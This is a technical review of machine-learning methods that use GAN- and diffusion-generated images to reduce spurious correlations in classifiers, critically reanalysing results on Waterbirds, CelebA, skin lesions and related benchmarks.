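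| Dataset | Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Larger subgroup gap of the two classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Ordinary training | 86.3% | 72.7% | 23.8 points |
| | Group DRO | 89.4% | 83.8% | 10.7 |
| | CAMEL | 90.9% | 89.1% | 1.0 |
| CelebA, undersampled | Ordinary training | 88.3% | 62.2% | 38.1 |
| | Group DRO | 90.9% | 82.2% | 11.9 |
| | CAMEL | 92.9% | 83.9% | 8.1 |
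| Digits | Ordinary training | 76.8% | 71.5% | 13.5 |
| | Group DRO | 96.4% | 93.3% | 4.8 |
| | CAMEL | 97.6% | 97.8% | 1.0 |

(CAMEL's average on the digits must be a mistake, because an average can't be lower than the worst subgroup. The separate subgroup accuracies imply about 98.1%.)

CAMEL beats group DRO by 5.3 points on Waterbirds, more than chance would explain in a test set of that size. On CelebA it leads by 1.7 points, which amounts to three of the 180 blond men. CAMEL nearly closes the gap between subgroups on Waterbirds, partly because it is less accurate than ordinary training on the common subgroups.

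The group DRO score on Waterbirds is lower than the 91.4% that Sagawa and colleagues reported for the same method. Sagawa's group enlarged each image slightly and kept only the centre, which removes some of the misleading background. Goel and colleagues kept the whole image, so their task is harder. CAMEL's 89.1% therefore can't be compared directly with the original group DRO result, and its lead over the uncropped baseline may not hold on cropped images.

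Goel and colleagues also used the digits to test whether CAMEL produces the invariance that motivates it. They trained an extra layer to predict, from the classifier's final features, whether a digit had a zigzag. This layer didn't influence the classifier's training. The estimated mutual information was 0.67 for ordinary training, 0.33 for group DRO and 0.02 for CAMEL, where 0.69 is the maximum. CDAT, which is designed to remove subgroup information, scored 0.69. So did invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which aims to learn features for which the same final layer is best for every subgroup. Their worst-group accuracies, 72.9% and 69.3% respectively, were also close to that of ordinary training.

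The difference between 0.69 and 0.02 is large, but the estimate is again a lower bound, since a better guesser might find subgroup information that this layer missed. The estimate also measures the weaker class-level condition, and only on digits, where adding a zigzag is a much simpler edit than replacing a forest with a lake.

### Whether the translations are needed

If CAMEL works because its image pairs differ only in subgroup, other kinds of pairs should work less well. Goel and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds by changing which images the consistency loss compares. One version pairs real images from different subgroups of a class, without matching the birds. Another replaces the CycleGAN with hand-made alterations, such as rotating the image, changing its colours, blanking out a patch or blending it with another image. The table gives worst-group accuracy, with the larger subgroup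 gap in brackets.

| Images compared | λ = 20 | λ = 50 | λ = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmatched real images | 74.2% (19.5) | 71.9% (23.4) | 74.2% (23.1) |
| Hand-made alterations | 87.5% (7.0) | 88.5% (6.5) | 79.2% (37.5) |
| CycleGAN translations | 82.0% (12.5) | 83.3% (10.8) | 89.1% (3.1) |
| Translations and alterations | 89.1% (0.2) | 90.6% (1.3) | 53.5% (19.4) |

Unmatched pairs do little better than ordinary training, which supports the idea that the two images should show the same bird. As Goel and colleagues had predicted, strong consistency (a large $\lambda$) helps with translations and hurts with hand-made alterations, perhaps because changing the colours can make a bird look like a different species.

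The best score with hand-made alterations is 88.5%, compared with 89.1% with translations. The hand-made alterations never put a landbird on a lake and don't need a CycleGAN, yet they beat the translations by about 5 points at the two lower values of $\lambda$. The translations have a clearer advantage in the subgroup gap, which is 3.1 points with translations and 6.5 with hand-made alterations.

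Even that comparison probably rests on few images. Almost all the accuracies in the table are multiples of 1/384, which is what three runs on 128 images would produce. The test set has 642 waterbirds on each background, but the validation set has 133, so these look like validation results. If so, the difference between 88.5% and 89.1% amounts to less than one image per run.

Much of the benefit may come from consistency training of any sensible kind, which makes it harder for a network to memorise its smallest subgroups. Goel and colleagues' loss curves support this. Adding the consistency loss to group DRO greatly narrowed the gap between training and validation error for the subgroup of 184 landbirds on water.

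The form of the loss seems to matter less. Goel and colleagues tried the consistency losses of two earlier methods, AugMix and Unsupervised Data Augmentation (UDA). AugMix gives the original image and every altered version equal weight, so the original counts for less as the number of subgroups grows. UDA compares the original with each version separately. With CycleGAN images, the AugMix loss lowered worst-group accuracy by 2.5 points and the UDA loss by 0.8. Waterbirds has only two subgroups per class, so it is a poor test of whether AugMix's equal weighting is a weakness when there are many subgroups.

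### Running CAMEL again

Goel and colleagues' main results omit the class-conditional objective without generated images, so they don't show how much the images add. Romiti and colleagues added this comparison when they reran CAMEL with the original code. The original experiments kept the standard data split and changed only the random seed, whereas Romiti and colleagues drew three new splits of Waterbirds and three new selections of the non-blond women in CelebA. The table gives worst-group accuracy, with the standard deviation over three runs in brackets.

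| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA, undersampled |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 66.9% (3.8) | 55.3% (0.7) |
| Group DRO | 81.0% (1.2) | 63.4% (19.0) |
| Class-conditional objective alone | 83.1% (3.7) | 83.0% (1.4) |
| CAMEL, best epoch on validation data | 76.8% (18.0) | 81.5% (3.9) |
| CAMEL, last epoch | 68.1% (6.9) | 58.0% (3.6) |
| CAMEL, as first reported | 89.1% (0.4) | 83.9% (1.3) |

The class-conditional objective did better without the translations than with them on both datasets. The comparison is somewhat unfair to CAMEL, because Romiti and colleagues tuned the objective separately for each run but used Goel and colleagues' published settings for CAMEL. The three CAMEL runs on Waterbirds had a standard deviation of 18 points, so at least one of them probably failed badly. CAMEL depends on GANs trained on 56 images, and its results could easily vary that much depending on which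 56 images are used.

When to stop training also matters. After the full 500 epochs (passes through the training data) on Waterbirds or 50 on CelebA, CAMEL was only one to three points better than ordinary training. Romiti and colleagues found the original procedure for choosing the epoch unclear, so they report results from both a chosen epoch and the full training run.

On CelebA, adding the translations narrowed the largest gap between any two subgroups from 7.1 to 5.1 points, but average accuracy fell from 88.9% to 84.5%. We would expect this if the classifier sometimes lowered the consistency loss by doing worse on the easier version of an image, but the evidence is weak because the averages varied a lot between runs.

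### The skin photographs

The skin lesion experiment is closest to the problem model patching is meant to solve. The training set had 8,062 benign images without a bandage, 7,420 benign images with one and 1,843 malignant images. Goel and colleagues trained the CycleGAN on 100 images from each benign subgroup and did not divide the malignant class into subgroups.

Worst-group accuracy was 65.6% for ordinary training, 65.0% for group DRO and 77.5% for CAMEL. Accuracy on malignant lesions rose from 65.6% with ordinary training to 78.9% with CAMEL. Only an appendix table identifies these scores as validation results. The researchers used the same validation set to choose their settings, so the scores are probably too high for all three methods. The validation set contains 204 malignant images, which gives a margin of error of about 6 points either way at 77.5%.

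The scores also depend on how the researchers chose the settings. AUROC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random malignant lesion as more suspicious than a random benign one, and medical studies often use it because it doesn't depend on a cut-off. When Goel and colleagues selected models by AUROC instead of worst-group accuracy, worst-group accuracy fell to 52.9% for ordinary training, 51.2% for group DRO and 66.7% for CAMEL. CAMEL still had the highest worst-group accuracy, but it did not improve AUROC, which was 92.5% for both CAMEL and ordinary training under the original selection.

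CAMEL found more of the cancers but did not rank the lesions any better overall. Part of the improvement may come from labelling more lesions "malignant", which a doctor could also do with the ordinary classifier by lowering its cut-off. A fair test would compare how many cancers each classifier finds at the same false-alarm rate.

None of these scores includes malignant lesions with bandages, because no real image shows one. Goel and colleagues made such images by cutting bandages out of benign photographs and pasting them onto malignant ones, and used them to produce heat maps of the regions that influence the prediction. In their example, the heat map for the ordinary classifier highlights the bandage, while the one for CAMEL's classifier, which correctly predicts "malignant", highlights the lesion. One heat map is weak evidence compared with Nauta and colleagues' test of their classifier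 on 361 pasted images.

CAMEL trains the classifier to give the same answer for a benign lesion with and without a bandage. This may carry over to malignant lesions, but the consistency loss never compares a malignant lesion with and without a bandage. The code release from Goel and colleagues lists data and settings for the three benchmarks but not for the skin photographs, so other researchers would have to reconstruct the skin experiment themselves.

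### Aligning features instead of predictions

The idea of training on matched versions has outlasted CycleGAN. Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026), in *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, use a diffusion model to put each bird on four new backgrounds. They then train the network to give similar features to different versions of the same bird, before it learns any class labels. If $u$ and $v$ are the features of two such versions, the loss is

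$$-\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(u,v)/\tau)}{\sum_{w\ne u}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(u,w)/\tau)}$$

where $\mathrm{sim}$ measures similarity, $w$ runs over all the other images in the batch, including $v$, and $\tau$ is a constant (0.2 here). The numerator pulls the two versions together, and the denominator pushes other birds away. A network that gave every image the same features would have a high loss, whereas CAMEL's consistency loss would be zero. The classifier then learns the labels, first with equal weight on every subgroup and later with group DRO.

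Training with the matching stage gave a worst-group accuracy of 92.5% on Waterbirds, averaged over three runs. When Yadav and colleagues skipped that stage and trained directly on the same generated images, worst-group accuracy was 89.6%. They conclude that the network must learn to ignore the changed backgrounds as well as train on the generated images.

The difference of 2.9 points is consistent with that, but skipping the stage also removes ten epochs of training. A better control would keep those epochs and pair two ordinary crops of the same image, without changing the background. Other choices had a larger effect on the score, which fell to 87.7% without the equal-weight phase and to 85.8% without lower learning rates for the earlier layers.

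## Generating examples of a rare subgroup with diffusion models

Like Yadav and colleagues, most researchers who now work on model patching start from a generator already trained on a very large collection of captioned pictures, which includes ducks on lawns and many blond men.

To train a diffusion model of this kind, researchers compress an image into a smaller array of numbers $z_0$, mix in random noise $\epsilon$, and adjust a network until it can estimate the noise:

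$$z_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,z_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,\qquad \mathcal L=\mathbb E\,\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)\rVert^2$$

Here $c$ is the text prompt, and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from about 1 to about 0 as $t$ rises, so the image is almost pure noise at the largest values of $t$. To generate an image, the trained model estimates the noise and removes a little of it at each of about 50 steps. The methods below change the prompt, the network's weights, or the part of the image that receives the noise.

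### Prompting a stock model

The simplest method needs only the names of the class and the spurious feature. In *Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification*, Basu, Gupta and colleagues (2026) prompted Stable Diffusion 1.4 with phrases such as "photo of a waterbird on land". They generated 5,000 images for each subgroup and trained a classifier on them.

They could also tell the model what to leave out, with a negative prompt $n$. At each step the network estimates the noise once for each prompt, and the generator exaggerates the difference:

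$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,n)+7.5\,\bigl(\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,n)\bigr)$$

For example, they used "blond hair" as the negative prompt to generate non-blond people. This worked badly for birds. More than half of the "waterbird on land" images they show contain water, even with "water" as the negative prompt. They suspect a bias in the generator, and the word "waterbird" may itself make water more likely to appear.

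An image generated with the wrong background does more harm than a wasted image, because it can reintroduce the correlation between background and bird type that the generated set was supposed to remove. Suppose half of the 5,000 images meant to show waterbirds on land show them on water instead. Then 7,500 of the 10,000 generated waterbirds have water behind them, compared with 5,000 of the 10,000 landbirds, so 60% of the birds on water are waterbirds.

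More specific prompts can help. An earlier method, From Fake to Real, uses prompts such as "a flamingo on pavement", but whoever writes them has to know which species belong to the class. The generated images may also not match the dataset, because Stable Diffusion's pictures look much more natural than the pasted-together scenes in Waterbirds. Basu and colleagues attribute part of the lower accuracy to this mismatch.

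### Fine-tuning on each subgroup

Basu and colleagues therefore adapted the generator to the training images. Their first technique, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them. A 1,000 by 1,000 matrix has a million weights. A correction of rank 16 is the product of a 1,000 by 16 matrix and a 16 by 1,000 matrix, so it has only 32,000 numbers to learn. They fitted one correction per subgroup and used the same number of images for each, equal to the size of the smallest subgroup (56 on Waterbirds).

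The second technique, DreamBooth, ties the training images to a new word, written [V]. People usually use it to reproduce one object, such as a particular dog, from three to five photographs. Basu and colleagues trained a model on up to 100 images from each subgroup and then prompted it with "photo of a [V] bird". The prompt no longer has to mention waterbirds or land, because [V] stands for whatever the images have in common.

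Photographs of different blond men have much less in common than five photographs of one dog, so Clustered DreamBooth splits each subgroup into clusters of similar images and trains a model on each. It finds the clusters with CLIP, a network that turns images and captions into lists of numbers, so that an image and a fitting caption get similar lists. The number of clusters per subgroup is the size of the smallest subgroup divided by 20, up to 20. This gives three clusters per subgroup on Waterbirds (12 models in total) and 20 on CelebA (80 models in total).

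The table shows worst-group accuracy for classifiers trained on each kind of image, after Basu and colleagues refitted the last layer on real images. UTKFace is a set of face photographs from which the classifier must predict gender. The researchers arranged the data so that most female faces are adults and most male faces are children. The second figure in each cell is for a training set with a bias ratio of 99.9%, meaning that the label and the spurious feature have their usual pairing in all but one in 1,000 images.

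| Generator | Waterbirds | CelebA | UTKFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | 74.6% / 69.9% | 76.4% / 77.1% | 62.0% / 67.8% |
| LoRA | 86.5% / 61.5% | 82.3% / 73.5% | 68.6% / 64.5% |
| DreamBooth | 89.3% / 82.4% | 82.1% / 78.8% | 57.9% / 66.9% |
| Clustered DreamBooth | 88.1% / 84.2% | 84.1% / 81.8% | 76.0% / 60.5% |

On the original Waterbirds, fine-tuning adds at least 12 points. Clustering adds nothing there, but on UTKFace it raises worst-group accuracy by 18 points. When Basu and colleagues looked at images of girls from a single DreamBooth model, they found a narrow range of ages and ethnic backgrounds. The clustered models produced more varied faces.

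At a bias ratio of 99.9%, the rare subgroups have too few images for fine-tuning. Basu and colleagues instead used models fine-tuned on the other subgroup of the same class, for example generating blond men with the model fine-tuned on blond women. They put extra weight on "male" in the prompt, added "female" to the negative prompt and, for the DreamBooth models, dropped [V], which made the images fit the description better. This worked fairly well for birds and celebrities with both versions of DreamBooth. On UTKFace, however, all three kinds of fine-tuning did worse than plain prompts. Basu and colleagues had to generate images of girls with models fine-tuned on boys, and some of these images were greyscale, some showed boys, and others looked nothing like the dataset.

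These results suggest that, for an almost empty subgroup, the outcome depends on whether the stock model can already draw the missing combination.

### Repainting part of a real image

Another approach keeps most of a real photograph. In *Leveraging Text-to-Image Generation for Handling Spurious Correlation*, Yazdan Parast, Azam and Akhtar (2025) take a photograph from a common subgroup and repaint the part that shows its class. For example, they turn a waterbird on a lake into a landbird on the same lake and change the label to match. They call the method diffusion driven balancing (DDB).

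DDB first learns a new word for each class by textual inversion. The generator, Stable Diffusion 2, stays frozen while training adjusts the word's numerical representation until "A photo of a [C] bird" reproduces 20 to 40 chosen images. A segmentation tool then takes the photograph and a word such as "animal", and returns a mask $M$ that is 1 on the bird and 0 elsewhere. The generator adds noise only inside the mask:

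$$z_t=(1-M)\odot z_0+M\odot\bigl(\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,z_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon\bigr)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means elementwise multiplication. The lake outside the mask stays unchanged, while the generator removes the noise inside the mask, guided by the prompt for a landbird.

The method depends on how well the mask selects the region to repaint. On CelebA, the masking tool has to find hair, so it fails for bald people and people in hats, and it sometimes selects the face as well. Yazdan Parast and colleagues allowed for masks that include the face by learning each word from pictures of the rare subgroup. If the mask covers a man's face and the word comes from pictures of non-blond women, the generator paints a non-blond woman, which is still an image they want. In MetaShift, a set of cat and dog photographs, many dogs were too small to repaint.

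The choice of images for the new word also affects the result. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 88.9% without textual inversion, 90.5% with 10 images, 89.9% with 20, 93.0% with 30 and 90.3% with 40. The headline result of 93.0% is therefore the best of five settings, and the other four differ by less than two points. Yadav and colleagues list DDB at 88.4% on the same dataset.

Yadav and colleagues do the reverse of DDB, keeping the bird and replacing the background, and they use a newer generator. They mask the bird, invert the mask, and have FLUX.1-Fill paint a new background from a prompt such as "lake" or "forest". They object that DDB keeps the original backgrounds, which may carry other cues specific to the dataset. Repainting the background also protects the class label, because the bird's pixels come from the real image. In DDB, a badly painted bird can leave a waterbird labeled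 "landbird".

Background repainting still relies on the generator producing the background described in the prompt. Yadav and colleagues assign each image to a subgroup according to its prompt, so an image generated from a "forest" prompt would count as land even if it contained a pond. It isn't clear how much the newer generator helps, since their training procedure also differs from the others.

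### Finding rare subgroups without labels

Prompting and fine-tuning require somebody to name the spurious feature in advance. DDB needs less information about the training set. It assumes that the images that are easiest for an ordinary classifier come from the common subgroups, and repaints those. This assumption held on Waterbirds, where 1,292 of the 1,300 easiest landbirds were on land. It hardly held on CelebA, where men made up 57% of the 12,000 easiest non-blond people, compared with 49% of all non-blond people in the balanced training set that DDB used. The other 43% were women, and repainting them produces blond women, who are already common.

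SAGE (Subpopulation-Aware Generative Enhancement), the method of Luo and colleagues, uses only class labels. It clusters the images of each class by their CLIP features, using an algorithm that sets the number of clusters automatically, and assigns each cluster a new word. Luo and colleagues then fine-tune Stable Diffusion 1.5 once for the whole dataset, training a LoRA adapter and the new words together on prompts of the form "a photo of [class], [cluster word]". On CelebA this took about 128 hours of GPU time.

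After training, SAGE generates more images from the rarer clusters. Similar images may have ended up in several clusters, so it first merges clusters of one class whose words have become nearly the same. It then draws the word $t_k$ with probability

$$P(t_k)=\frac{1}{|G_m|}\cdot\frac{1/N(G_m)}{\sum_{G'}1/N(G')}$$

where $G_m$ is the merged group that contains cluster $k$, $|G_m|$ is the number of clusters in it, and $N(G_m)$ is its number of training images. The sum runs over the merged groups of all classes.

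Suppose a training set has one cluster of 300 landbirds in forests and two clusters of 50 landbirds on lakes. Without merging, the weights would be 1/300, 1/50 and 1/50, and 92% of the new images would show lakes. Merging the two lake clusters gives weights of 1/300 and 1/100, so 25% of the new images show forests and 75% show lakes, split equally between the two lake words. SAGE generates as many images as the training set contains, in this case about 100 forest and 300 lake images, which brings each background to about 400.

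Real datasets have far more groups, and the balance is rougher. Luo and colleagues estimate that the share of landbirds on water rose from 3.8% to 21.6%, and the share of waterbirds on land from 1.2% to 12.5%. They based these estimates on the makeup of the source clusters and did not check the backgrounds in the generated images. Favouring rare groups raised worst-group accuracy to 77.5%, compared with 76.1% when every group was drawn equally often. Both figures were measured before the last-layer step, which produces most of SAGE's gain.

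All of this assumes that the clusters follow the spurious feature. To test it, Luo and colleagues measured purity, the share of images that have the most common background or gender in their cluster. It was 93.7% on Waterbirds, 98.2% on CelebA and 72.5% on MetaShift. Purity on Waterbirds would be high even without clustering, because most birds have their usual background. A single cluster for each kind of bird would score 86% on the same images. The equivalent figures are 58% for CelebA and 63% for MetaShift. When Luo and colleagues replaced CLIP with another image network, DINOv2, purity on Waterbirds fell to 86.9%, barely better than without clustering.

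Average purity can also hide a failure on the smallest subgroup. A purity of 98.2% means that about 3,300 of the 182,637 faces in the CelebA test are in clusters where the other gender dominates. The data contain only 1,569 blond men, so the average could be that high even if no cluster consisted mainly of blond men. The sample images from Waterbirds are more encouraging, because two clusters of only 25 images each appear to contain birds on the unusual background.

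Rare clusters can also reflect something harmless, such as an unusual pose or lighting. The formula depends only on cluster size, so 25 birds in flight would get as many new images as 25 birds on the wrong background. Luo and colleagues argue that the extra variety may still help the classifier, and they keep all the real images.

### Filtering out bad images

With thousands of generated images per subgroup, researchers usually let another model decide which ones to keep. Basu and colleagues rank each image $I$ by a CLIP score:

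$$\text{score}(I)=\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sim}(I,\text{“Photo of a [class]”})+(1-\alpha)\cdot\mathrm{sim}(I,\bar z^{\,g})$$

The first term measures how well the image fits the class name. The second measures how close the image is to $\bar z^{\,g}$, the average of the real images in subgroup $g$. They set $\alpha$ to 0.5 and keep the top 75% of each subgroup.

On Waterbirds, Clustered DreamBooth reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.1% with this filter and 84.9% with a random 75% of the images. On CelebA, the figures were 84.1% and 81.1%. But when Basu and colleagues kept every Waterbirds image, the classifier also reached 88.1%. Discarding a random quarter shouldn't lower accuracy by three points, especially since it stayed between 87.8% and 89.3% when they varied the number of generated images from 5,000 to 20,000. Some of the filter's apparent benefit is probably noise.

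Filtering seems more useful when more of the images are bad. At the 99.9% bias ratio, keeping the top 75% of images gave 84.2%, compared with 81.8% for keeping them all. But the filter is also weaker in that case, because with so few real examples of the rare subgroup, Basu and colleagues had no average to compare with and used only the class name. A waterbird on a lake fits "Photo of a waterbird", so the score would not filter it out of the "waterbird on land" set.

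DDB uses the ordinary classifier as its filter, with two tests. The first rejects a repainted image if the classifier still gives the old class at least as high a probability as it gives that class's training images on average. In that case the repainting has probably changed very little. The second test uses integrated gradients, a way of dividing a change in the classifier's output among the pixels. For an original $x$ and a repainted version $x'$, it computes

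$$\rho=\sum_{k\in M}(x'_k-x_k)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f_{\text{new}}\bigl(x+a(x'-x)\bigr)}{\partial x_k}\,da$$

The integral adds up each pixel's effect on the score for the new class as the original image gradually changes into the repainted one. DDB keeps the image if the total over the masked pixels, $\rho$, exceeds a threshold. The contributions of all pixels add up to the whole change in score, so if nothing outside the mask has changed, $\rho$ is the amount by which the score for the new class rose.

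The two tests removed 38% of the repainted birds and 299 of the 400 dogs that DDB had tried to turn into cats. With the tests, worst-group accuracy rose from 91.3% to 93.0% on Waterbirds, from 81.7% to 85.8% on CelebA and from 80.6% to 81.2% on MetaShift. The CelebA gain is the largest, but if blond men were still the worst subgroup, it amounts to about seven more photographs classified correctly.

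Filtering the images with this classifier has a drawback, because it is the classifier that needs correcting. It relies partly on the background, so it may still label a well-painted landbird "waterbird" because of the lake. DDB could then discard the images that would correct this mistake. The first test is fairly lenient, since a small drop in probability can be enough, but a high threshold in the second test would make DDB more likely to discard these images.

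Neither filter checks whether the accepted images are varied. A hundred near-identical images of girls could each get a high CLIP score, and the classifier would then train on a balanced set in which one subgroup had little variety. Worst-group accuracy might not reveal this, because it averages over all test images of girls. Detecting it would require separate results by age or ethnic background, and rare subgroups seldom have enough test images for that.

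### When generators train on generated images

Generated images can also end up in the training data of the next generator. In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) simulated this with chains of models, each trained on the output of the one before. One chain began with CelebA, where the classifiers predicted whether a face was labeled "attractive". Within ten generations, the minority gender's share of the generated faces fell to 0%, and the classifiers' accuracy dropped by 15%.

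The loss showed up only on real test data. When Wyllie and colleagues tested each classifier in the chain against labels from its predecessor, accuracy was close to 100% and the groups had nearly equal error rates.

Training on half real and half generated data greatly slowed the deterioration. Wyllie and colleagues also tried drawing each training batch as evenly as possible from every combination of class and group, which reduced the unfairness on most datasets. It did not help on FairFace, a set of faces balanced across seven racial groups, because the first generator had already failed to produce adequate faces for six of the groups and resampling could not supply them.

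Model patching is a milder case because it normally generates images only once and keeps the real ones. Earlier theoretical work also suggests that amplification is avoidable. Taori and Hashimoto (2022) showed in *Data Feedback Loops* that a loop is more stable when people label a larger share of the data and when the model's predictions are about as biased as its training data, rather than more biased. Stock generators that ignore "on land" do not meet the second condition.

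In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) report a similar pattern in text. They repeatedly trained a small language model on biographies it had written itself, each beginning with the first 30 tokens (words or parts of words) of a real one. They then tested how well it identified people's occupations from real biographies. Their measure of the difference in accuracy between men and women rose from 13.2 to 15.8 after one round and 20.4 after four.

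Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows before the usual signs of damage appear. One of those signs, perplexity, measures how poorly a model predicts a text. It improved throughout, but they computed it on the model's own writing, which may have become more predictable. The score on a general knowledge test is better evidence. It barely moved in the first round, from 42.1% to 42.0%, but had fallen to 33.8% by the fourth, so bias grew only briefly before the damage showed. In a second version, where the model wrote whole biographies after seeing three real examples, the difference between men and women peaked after two rounds and was almost back to its starting level by the fifth. By then the model identified 71.7% of occupations correctly, down from 80.1% at the start.

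## Combining generated and real examples in training

The simplest way to use generated images is to add them to the real ones and train the classifier as before. Goel and colleagues found in 2020 that this helps little with images from several GANs, and Luo and colleagues found the same in 2026 with SAGE's diffusion model. The table gives worst-group accuracy from the first study in its first three rows and from the second in its last three.

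| Dataset and generator | Real images only | Generated images added, ordinary training | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, CycleGAN | 72.7% | 76.9% | 89.1% |
| Waterbirds, Augmented CycleGAN | 72.7% | 63.1% | 84.9% |
| CelebA (undersampled), StarGAN v2 | 62.2% | 65.9% | 80.7% |
| Waterbirds, SAGE | 73.2% | 77.5% | 89.5% |
| CelebA, SAGE | 44.6% | 49.8% | 85.7% |
| MetaShift, SAGE | 64.2% | 70.3% | 79.1% |

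The full method is model patching in the first three rows. In the last three, it also retrains the last layer on a balanced set of generated images.

Simply adding the images gained four to six points in five cases and lost almost ten in the sixth. Even the gains are uncertain, because Luo and colleagues trained once for each figure in the middle column, and ordinary training on Waterbirds had a standard deviation of 4.2 points between runs. The StarGAN gain amounts to classifying six or seven more of the 180 blond men correctly.

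Average accuracy improved more clearly. On Waterbirds, CycleGAN images raised it from 86.3% to 91.8%. Most of that rise must have come from landbirds, which make up 78% of the test set, since accuracy rose much less for waterbirds on land.

Which images are added also matters. Luo and colleagues tried adding the same number of images from an unmodified Stable Diffusion, prompted only with the class name. Worst-group accuracy was 70.5% on Waterbirds, 44.1% on CelebA and 65.6% on MetaShift, so these images made results worse on two of the three datasets. Accuracy was five to seven points higher with SAGE's images, but SAGE both fine-tunes the generator and favours rare clusters, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

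### The generator as a new spurious feature

In *From Fake to Real*, Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer (2023) attribute the weak results to a spurious feature of the added images, which is that they are generated. Balancing Waterbirds with generated images, for example, would introduce this feature.

| Source and background | Landbirds | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| Real, on land | 3,498 | 56 |
| Real, on water | 184 | 1,057 |
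| Generated, on land | 0 | 1,001 |
| Generated, on water | 3,314 | 0 |

The background alone no longer predicts the label, but the background combined with whether the image is real or generated predicts it very well. A classifier that can recognise generated images could learn that birds on water are landbirds in generated images and waterbirds in real ones, with the reverse rule for land. It would classify 97.4% of the 9,110 training images correctly without using any features of the birds. The test images are all real, so it would classify them by background alone and get every waterbird on land wrong.

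Qraitem and colleagues prove that adding generated images can never remove this link completely. Let $Y$ be the class, $B$ the background and $G$ the source, real or generated. Suppose that in the real data one class appears more often on background $b$ than on $b'$, and another class more often on $b'$ than on $b$. Then, whatever generated images somebody adds,

$$P(Y\mid B,G)\neq P(Y)$$

To see why, suppose the label were independent of background and source. Real images on water would then have to make up the same share of both classes, and so would real images on land. If $T_w$ and $T_l$ are the total numbers of waterbirds and landbirds after the additions, this means

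$$\frac{1057}{T_w}=\frac{184}{T_l}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{56}{T_w}=\frac{3498}{T_l}$$

Dividing the first equation by the second gives 18.9 = 0.05, which is impossible. Generated images change only the totals, which cancel in the division.

The theorem covers only adding images to the real set. It doesn't apply if someone first discards real images until all four subgroups are equal in size and then adds a balanced generated set, but this would leave only 224 real images. The theorem also doesn't measure how strong the remaining link is, and the link is harmless unless the classifier can tell real images from generated ones. Qraitem and colleagues assume that it can, citing earlier work which found that diffusion models leave detectable fingerprints in their images.

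An experiment tested the idea on SpuCo Animals, a dataset of large dogs, small dogs, landbirds and waterbirds in which each class has a usual background. One classifier trained on real data plus enough generated images to make the subgroups equal in size. Another trained on all the real data plus a generated set whose subgroups were equal in size. On generated test images, the first classifier had a worst-group accuracy of 68.7% and the second 80.7%. The shortcut would lead to this difference, because the background was correlated with the label only in the first classifier's generated training images.

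On real test images, the second classifier fell to 48.9%, as we would expect if it had learned to rely on the animal in generated images and on the background in real ones. Part of the drop is probably because generated images are easier to classify. Even the classifier from Qraitem and colleagues' own method scored 89.2% on generated images and 72.6% on real ones. *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains* (2026) reports that all its classifiers recognised more of the generated images than of matched real ones. If a classifier can already classify the generated images easily, training on them can't improve it much.

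Basu and colleagues report a case in which mixing generated and real images failed. They combined images from Clustered DreamBooth with real ones in two ways and compared the resulting worst-group accuracy with that of their own two-stage method.

| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | UTKFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real images only | 63.7% | 47.8% | 74.3% |
| All real images plus a balanced generated set | 77.9% | 48.3% | 74.8% |
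| Real and generated images mixed so that subgroups are equal | 79.1% | 46.7% | 70.4% |
| Generated images first, then the last layer on real images | 88.1% | 84.1% | 76.0% |

On CelebA, balancing the subgroups with generated images worked no better than using no generated images, even though it should have removed the correlation between hair colour and gender. Basu and colleagues attribute this to the visual mismatch between generated and real images. That is consistent with the shortcut, though they didn't test for it. On UTKFace, the order of training made little difference.

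### Generated images first, real images second

From Fake to Real, by Qraitem and colleagues, first trains the classifier on a balanced set of generated images and then fine-tunes it on the real data. Each stage uses only one source, so whether an image is real or generated can't help the classifier predict its label.

From Fake to Real reports results averaged over three datasets and bias ratios from 90% to 99.9%. Its two-stage method, with ordinary training in the second stage, reached a worst-group accuracy of 70.3%, compared with 52.6% for adding a balanced generated set in a single stage. But the single-stage method reached 69.0% when combined with a method such as group DRO that treated real and generated images as separate subgroups. So training that accounts for whether images are real or generated can recover most of the accuracy lost by mixing them. Using group DRO or resampling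 in the second stage raised the two-stage method's accuracy by about three points.

On SpuCo Animals, the order of the training stages mostly affected the worst subgroup. Worst-group accuracy was 30.6% with real images only and 51.2% with generated images only. Training on generated images and then real ones gave 72.6%, and the reverse order gave 59.6%. Average accuracy over subgroups was almost the same for both orders (83.4% and 82.8%). Qraitem and colleagues suspect that a classifier trained last on generated images overfits to them.

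The balance of the first stage matters too. On a task of recognising smiles in celebrity photographs, they compared several sets of images for pretraining:

| First stage | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 58.9% |
| Generated images with the same bias as the real data | 69.6% |
| Generated images from prompts that don't mention gender | 77.6% |
| Balanced generated images | 82.3% |

Almost half the gain came from pretraining on images that repeated the bias. Extra training on the task apparently helps by itself, and balancing the images adds another 12.7 points. Image quality seems to matter less. When Qraitem and colleagues degraded the generated images for UTKFace with pixelation, blur and noise, worst-group accuracy fell from 56.2% to 50.6%, which was still well above that of the single-stage methods with undamaged images.

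Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*, found an even larger effect of training order on chest CT scans for COVID-19. They measured the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for guessing, in ten groups defined by sex and age. Training on 40,000 generated image slices mixed with 500 real ones gave 0.157 in the worst group. Pretraining on the same 40,000 and then fine-tuning on 585 real slices gave 0.524.

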